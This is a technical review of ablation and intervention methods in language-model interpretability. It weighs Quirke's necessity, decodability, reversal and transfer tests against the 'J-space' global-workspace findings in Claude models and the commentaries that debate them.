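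The result also shows that ablating ten directions can be a larger intervention in one model than in another. Those directions may make up a larger share of what a smaller model needs to write coherently, although the researchers don't establish why Haiku differs. The effects of damage in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* also depended on model size. Damage to a single layer caused many symptoms in models with about a billion parameters but no detectable ones in a model with 7 billion. When several layers of the larger model were damaged at once, zeroing a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix produced repetitive loops in 41% of responses, compared with 2% for one type of attention matrix. Testing only single layers would have missed this difference, and heavier damage might have hidden it.

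Changing a component's strength without removing it sometimes improves performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that eliminating attention sinks worsened performance, while moderately weakening them improved it. Yu and colleagues found that making the super weight somewhat larger improved accuracy very slightly. Removing a component entirely can't show whether its normal strength is too high or too low for the task.

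Partial damage to components that support everything a model does can also look like damage to reasoning. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many MLP blocks, called "experts". *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a very small number of experts are crucial to output quality, particularly in mathematics. These experts might do something specific to mathematics, but they could just as well support all the model's work, with accuracy falling most in mathematics because one error in a chain of steps can spoil the answer.

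### Turning a collapse into evidence about function

When an ablation makes every ability fail, researchers can learn more by starting with a version too weak to cause any deficit, strengthening it gradually, and recording which abilities fail first. They can then compare this order with the order in which abilities fail under other disturbances of the same size. As in the tests for task difficulty, the comparison would show whether the order reflects only how fragile the tasks are.

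The next step is to leave the ablation in place and restore only part of the component's normal content, since restoring all of it would undo the ablation. Yu and colleagues removed Llama-7B's super weight, then returned the massive activation to its normal value without restoring the weight. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. So the super weight works partly through that activation, and we could not have learned this from the original collapse.

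Much of the damage remained, since perplexity was still 721. The recovery was also uneven: the reported scores on two of the seven tests returned to their original values, to two decimal places, while accuracy on LAMBADA rose only from 0.5% to 12.8%. An exact recovery is surprising in a model that still predicts text so badly, so the 42% figure needs checking.

If restoring a component's average output brings back every ability, as it does for massive activations, the component is probably infrastructure for those tasks. If an ability returns only when researchers restore the component's output for the current prompt, that output carries information the task uses.

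A similar test could help explain a collapse caused by a strong J-space ablation. In the question about the animal that spins webs, researchers could restore only *spider* to its usual strength and leave the other directions ablated. As a control, they could restore an unrelated concept by the same amount. If Claude answered "8" only after they restored *spider*, the recovery would depend on that concept and not just on making the activation more normal. If neither restoration helped, the remaining ablation might still be too strong for Claude to use the concept, and they would have to repeat the test with a weaker ablation.

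## Tests that show what a component does, beyond showing that it is needed

When a task fails after an ablation, and the failure isn't a side effect of the method, the model needs the component for that task, but the failure doesn't show what the component does. It might supply the content of a computation, such as the fact that the animal in question is a spider. It might enable the computation by switching on a circuit that gets its content from elsewhere. Or it might keep that circuit's input usable, for example by cancelling a background signal that would otherwise mask the content.

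### Equally necessary parts with different functions

Consider a system that answers questions about legs, half of them about spiders and half about ants. Its last circuit reads the number

r = g·x + 5 − k

and answers "8" if r is positive and "6" otherwise. The content x is +1 for a spider and −1 for an ant. The switch g is 1 for every question about legs. The 5 is a background value from another part of the system, and the correction k, which is also 5, cancels it. In the intact system r equals x, so every answer is right.

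| Component | Set to zero | Copied from an ant question into a spider question |
|---|---|---|
| Content, x | Always answers "6", so 50% correct | Answer changes from "8" to "6" |
| Switch, g | Always answers "6", so 50% correct | No change |
| Correction, k | Always answers "8", so 50% correct | No change |

Each ablation reduces the system's performance to chance, and putting the missing value back restores it each time. Copying a value from one question to another is more informative, because only x depends on the animal. A probe would be less reliable, since it could also detect information about the animal that the system doesn't use.

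### Four questions about one component

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often combine when they assign a role to a component.

| Property | Experiment | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the component and measure the damage | What the component contributes |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to read task information from its output | Whether the model uses that information |
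| Ablation reversal | Remove it, then restore its normal output on the same prompt | Whether that output is specific to the task's content |
| Transfer | Copy its output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another | Whether the model normally relies on this route |

Quirke asked these questions about attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts required one step of arithmetic, comparison, or reasoning about digits, dates or clock times. Factual questions served as a control. Quirke zeroed heads and ranked them by the damage to performance on one kind of prompt minus the largest damage on any other kind. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, ablating the top five heads produced a cleanly selective deficit. A classifier could also identify the kind of prompt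 from the selected heads' outputs, with 76% to 93% accuracy.

Qwen's heads for clock times seemed a promising place to look for a stored operation such as "add". Ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts its probability to about 15% of the original value. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486. The leading head seemed to act while the model read the question, because restoring its normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens.

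Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt about adding times into a matching prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which more than triples its probability. This doesn't show that the copied output transferred addition, because the rise was larger, at 1.338, when Quirke copied the output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. The head's output evidently carried something general about the prompt rather than addition in particular.

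Eight heads or sets of heads passed the reversal test at the prompt's tokens, but none transferred an operation cleanly. In one extreme case, restoring a Llama head repaired all the damage to performance on questions about digits, but copying it between prompts changed the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by only 0.001.

These heads might work like the switch or the correction in the toy system. Or the operation might be spread over many heads and MLP blocks, so that copying a few heads is not enough to transfer it. Quirke ran the transfer test with all its controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation.

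The method may also miss some transferable operations. To check it, Quirke used a "function vector", a direction known to represent a task. Adding it to an incomplete prompt raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but adding it to a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite task had no effect. The transfer test requires this second, harder kind of change. Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract digits. One of them stored the operation compactly enough to move, and there the intervention succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The negative results in the larger models show that a component can be necessary, decodable and restorable without passing a transfer test, but they don't show that those models lack transferable operations.

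### Turning the spider into an ant

The J-space swaps also test for transfer, but most of them change what the model operates on, whereas Quirke tried to change which operation it performs. In one swap from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers used the prompt about the animal that spins webs and exchanged *spider* for *ant* in the J-space at every token position. Claude's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

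Swaps also worked across languages and on planned words. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude normally gives the Chinese word for "big", while the lens shows the English words *big* and *bigger*. Swapping these for *long* and *longer* changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". In the couplet about the soldier, swapping the planned rhyme *fight* for *light* changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap also affected the word before the rhyme.

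The researchers measured how often this works on 50 two-hop questions, replacing each original concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top choice. Swaps succeeded 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could succeed merely because the vector for *ant* already contained some of the vector for *6*. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself, at different depths in the model. If the intermediate swap worked only because it also inserted part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. On the successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the median case. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda accepts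 this as evidence that Claude works out the intermediate first, although the easier questions used on Qwen did not show the same advantage for intermediates.

Success rates vary more widely outside the Claude family. Wang and Reid ran two-hop swaps on three open models and succeeded 52%, 29% and 6% of the time. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the approach to models that process images, using 40 questions about the capitals of countries identified by their flags. Changing the representation of the country could redirect the final answer. Changing the representation of the capital as well gave the experimenters better control, which suggests that the first change does not always alter the capital's representation.

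One J-space experiment comes closer to moving an operation. Both versions of the prompt listed Claude's past choices between A and B, ending with A. In one version the last outcome had made Claude happy, and in the other it had made Claude sad. Claude had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch. The lens showed words such as *repeat* in the happy version and *switch* in the sad one. When the researchers replaced each prompt's strategy in the J-space with the other's, Claude's choice reversed in both directions. Nanda finds this example especially convincing. However, the experiment used a single pair of prompts, and a control like Quirke's would strengthen it, for example by installing *repeat* from a differently worded prompt that also calls for repeating.

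### The J-space part of a concept and the rest

The comparison described earlier suggests that swapping the J-space part of a concept's representation works better than swapping the rest, even though the rest is much larger. Swapping the J-space part redirected 61% of answers to two-hop questions, while swapping the rest redirected 28%, or 6% when the relevant J-space content was held fixed.

The fall to 6% may understate what the remainder can do alone. Holding the J-space at its normal values blocks the route through it, but also keeps *spider* active there while the remainder represents *ant*. The result shows that *spider* usually wins when the two compete. Researchers could remove both concepts from the J-space before swapping the remainder, to test whether the remainder can determine the answer without that competition.

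The contrast was even greater when Claude only had to report a concept. The researchers asked it to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced the chosen concept, such as soccer, with another, such as rugby. The J-space part of each concept's representation accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, but swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so on 5% of trials, and on none when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

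Some of this difference arises because the researchers selected the J-lens vectors for their influence on what the model says. The two-hop result is better evidence of a role in reasoning, because Claude never has to say "ant" in that experiment, and a tendency to say "ant" would not by itself produce the answer "6".

### One concept, many uses

Gurnee and co-authors tested whether the J-space is a general mechanism, beyond the single question about an animal's legs, by making the same swap in prompts that use a concept in different ways. After they swapped *France* for *China*, Claude gave China's capital, language and continent when the prompts asked for those of France. The circuits that supply these facts can therefore all use the same vector.

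The full test covered four uses for each of four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each use was tested with twelve pairs of concepts, for a total of 192 trials. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. How closely the model's activations aligned with each concept's J-lens vector before the intervention predicted success. This alignment was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

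The researchers give two possible explanations for the failure with numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, in which case the J-space carries fewer kinds of content than its name suggests. Alternatively, the J-lens vectors for number words may poorly match the directions in which Claude represents numbers. A swap using those vectors would then fail even if numbers pass through the model's true workspace.

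Researchers could help decide between these readings by deriving the number directions from many prompts that imply the same number, as they did for the intermediates in the two-hop comparison. If swapping along these directions changed the answers for all four uses, Claude would have a shared representation of numbers that the J-lens had missed. If each use responded only to a different direction, Claude would probably be handling numbers through separate routes. J-space swaps do work for some numbers, since changing the intermediate result 21 in the arithmetic experiment described earlier changed the final answer.

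The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that do not depend on the J-space. Completing "the capital of France is" takes only that one step, yet swapping the country in the J-space can change the answer. Both findings can be true if Claude normally recalls the capital by another route but also responds to *China* when someone puts it in the J-space. Quirke cites earlier work showing that this kind of intervention can act through a dormant pathway that has no part in the normal behaviour.

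A swap therefore shows that a representation can determine an answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. For two-hop questions, the ablation provides evidence of that reliance. For one-step recall, the swaps may show only that the J-space can supply a country that the model normally gets from elsewhere.

### The heads that carry J-space content

If many circuits use the J-space, something must carry its contents to circuits at other token positions. Gurnee and co-authors looked for attention heads that specialise in this and found the ones whose removal reduced experiential language in the experiment described earlier.

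The researchers scored each head on how strongly it passed on J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and on how faithfully it did so, meaning whether a head that received *spider* produced something closer to *spider* than to other words. They called the top 1% of heads in the J-space's layers "broadcast heads". For comparison, they selected the best heads in the same way for other sets of directions, including a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. None of the comparison heads scored as well on both properties.

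Switching off the broadcast heads changed the J-space more than it changed the model's next word. The next word differed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the researchers switched off random heads. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% for random heads in the same layers.

Switching off the broadcast heads had a much larger effect on Claude's reports. The researchers pushed Claude's activations along the vector for a concept, such as *lightning*, throughout the user's message. The message explained that someone might have implanted a thought and asked Claude to report any it detected. Claude normally named the concept in 54% of cases, but with the broadcast heads off it did so in 9%. Switching off random heads caused no such drop.

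Ablating these heads is still a test of necessity, but the researchers could use the scores to predict specifically what should fail. The heads copy J-space content between positions, so removing them should impair a task in which Claude has to use content from one position at another. This makes transport a more plausible function for the heads than if the researchers had found them only by looking for a deficit.

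The test is also unusually favourable to the hypothesis, because the researchers chose heads for their ability to copy J-lens vectors, then injected a J-lens vector that attention had to carry to the answer. It would have been surprising if the heads had made no difference. Switching off the same heads during translation, silent arithmetic and sonnet writing would better test how general their role is. Performance should drop on all three tasks if one small group of heads carries J-space content for all of them. If each task depends on a different group, the tasks have less in common than the J-space ablation suggests.

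### A set, a stream or a workspace

The researchers call the J-space a global workspace after the theory of the brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the workspace has limited capacity and broadcasts whatever it selects to all the brain's specialised processors. In Dehaene and Naccache's (2026) version, information in the workspace becomes available for flexible processing, such as reasoning and report.

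In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long divide the claim about language models into three increasingly strong claims.

| Claim | What it requires | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report and flexible use | Strong evidence |
| Privileged stream | These representations form a unified whole, for example by competing for entry and sharing mechanisms | Suggestive evidence, but not established |
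| Global workspace in the theory's full sense | The stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to each | Not established |

They don't object to the researchers' use of the word "workspace", but they worry that readers will take evidence for a privileged set of representations as evidence for a single mechanism. Some representations might be accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, with little connection between the two groups.

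The J-space ablation removes whichever J-lens vectors are most active, so it would remove arithmetic content during arithmetic and literary content during creative writing. A model with many separate channels could therefore fail at the same wide range of tasks as a model with one shared channel, which weakens the inference from a selective deficit to a general mechanism.

Evidence that J-lens vectors have unusually wide influence doesn't settle the matter either. MLP blocks in the middle of the model amplify these vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. But Butlin and co-authors point out that the lens selects vectors by their effect on later output, so it was likely to find influential ones in any case. The vectors could also all be influential in separate ways. Butlin and co-authors consider the results on broadcast heads inconclusive too, because the scores are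 averages and the heads might carry only fragments of the J-space or copy it imperfectly.

#### Capacity and competition

Competition for limited space would be better evidence of a unified stream. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens at any comma, and this number did not grow as the list went on. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words in the category appeared after the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals quickly disappeared from the lens.

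Dehaene and Naccache take these results to mean that the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas at once. Butlin and co-authors are more cautious about measuring capacity with the J-lens, because the model's workspace may contain concepts the lens cannot detect. The results suggest that one topic displaces another, but a model could also drop the animals because they no longer help it predict a list of colours.

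The theory also predicts "ignition", a sudden commitment to one interpretation as information enters the workspace. To test for it, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries, A and B, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

input = (1 − α)·B + α·A.

As α increased gradually from 0 to 1, the activation in the early layers moved gradually from one country towards the other. From about 38% of the way through the model, where the J-space begins to carry readable content, the activation stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

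Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind and see the result as a step towards demonstrating ignition. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel offers a simpler interpretation, arguing that the model is merely settling on one reading of an ambiguous input. The data are consistent with this, because the abrupt switch occurred in the activation as a whole, although it sharpened somewhat earlier in the J-space. The switch therefore need not reflect competition for entry to the J-space in particular.

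#### How close is the analogy with the brain?

Dehaene and Naccache are the most favourable of the invited commentators. They point to the J-space's limited capacity, its broad connections and the many computations that use the same representation. They also emphasise that deliberate reasoning depends on the J-space while routine processing happens elsewhere, as in their account of the brain.

They also identify important differences. On their theory, the brain's workspace relies on specialised neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in units that also carry other information. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, but a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Its nearest equivalents to a loop are the sequence of layers and the text it writes and then reads back. These differences have little bearing on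 whether Claude uses the J-space to pass on intermediate results, but they make it risky to predict other properties of the J-space from what neuroscientists know about the brain.

Nanda is persuaded that models have a "working memory" for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it. He takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace, and he is not convinced of all the finer claims about its structure. His group reproduced several of the J-space findings on Qwen3.6-27B, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks errors in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could explain those failures.

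Hoel's main objection is that the researchers reduced the workspace to reportability by deriving the J-space from what the model is disposed to say. He therefore finds it unsurprising that reportable information also appears in reasoning and influences later layers. Wide influence on later layers may follow from the definition, as Butlin and co-authors also suggest. But the objection is weaker against the two-hop swaps, because the definition does not guarantee that a disposition to say "ant" will change the model's count of legs.

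Hoel also questions whether other models have a workspace of the same shape. In Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the J-lens vectors divides the layers into three fairly distinct blocks, and the researchers identify the middle one as the workspace. They acknowledge that the transitions are more gradual in some models. An early analysis of open models, which Hoel discusses but did not carry out, shows no sharp division. Nanda's group found blocks in Qwen too, but they were less distinct, and the middle region seemed to contain two or three overlapping bands. These results count against a universal three-part structure, but a model could pass intermediate results through shared directions without sharp boundaries between its layers.

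### A workspace that the model hardly uses

Finding the right structure in a model would not establish what that structure does. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a model built with specialised modules, a limited workspace filled by competition and a broadcast to every module. Its design has every feature that Butlin and co-authors would look for in a global workspace.

The experimenters then zeroed everything the modules received through the broadcast, and none of the model's outputs changed. When they zeroed the workspace at the point where the output stage reads it, the model lost 405 answers out of 2,048. Although the model's accuracy did not show it, the workspace was supplying answers to the output stage, but the modules made little use of the broadcast.

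Someone who had ablated the whole workspace would have seen a deficit and might have wrongly attributed it to the lost broadcast. The same mistake is possible with the J-space, because its vectors are by definition directions that influence the model's output. The spider swap is evidence that the J-space does more than hold words ready for output, since *ant* changes the answer without appearing in it. For translation and summaries, where the evidence comes mainly from ablation, researchers could hide J-space content from the middle layers while leaving it available to the last few. If the model still failed at these tasks, the middle layers must have been using that content to determine what the model would say.
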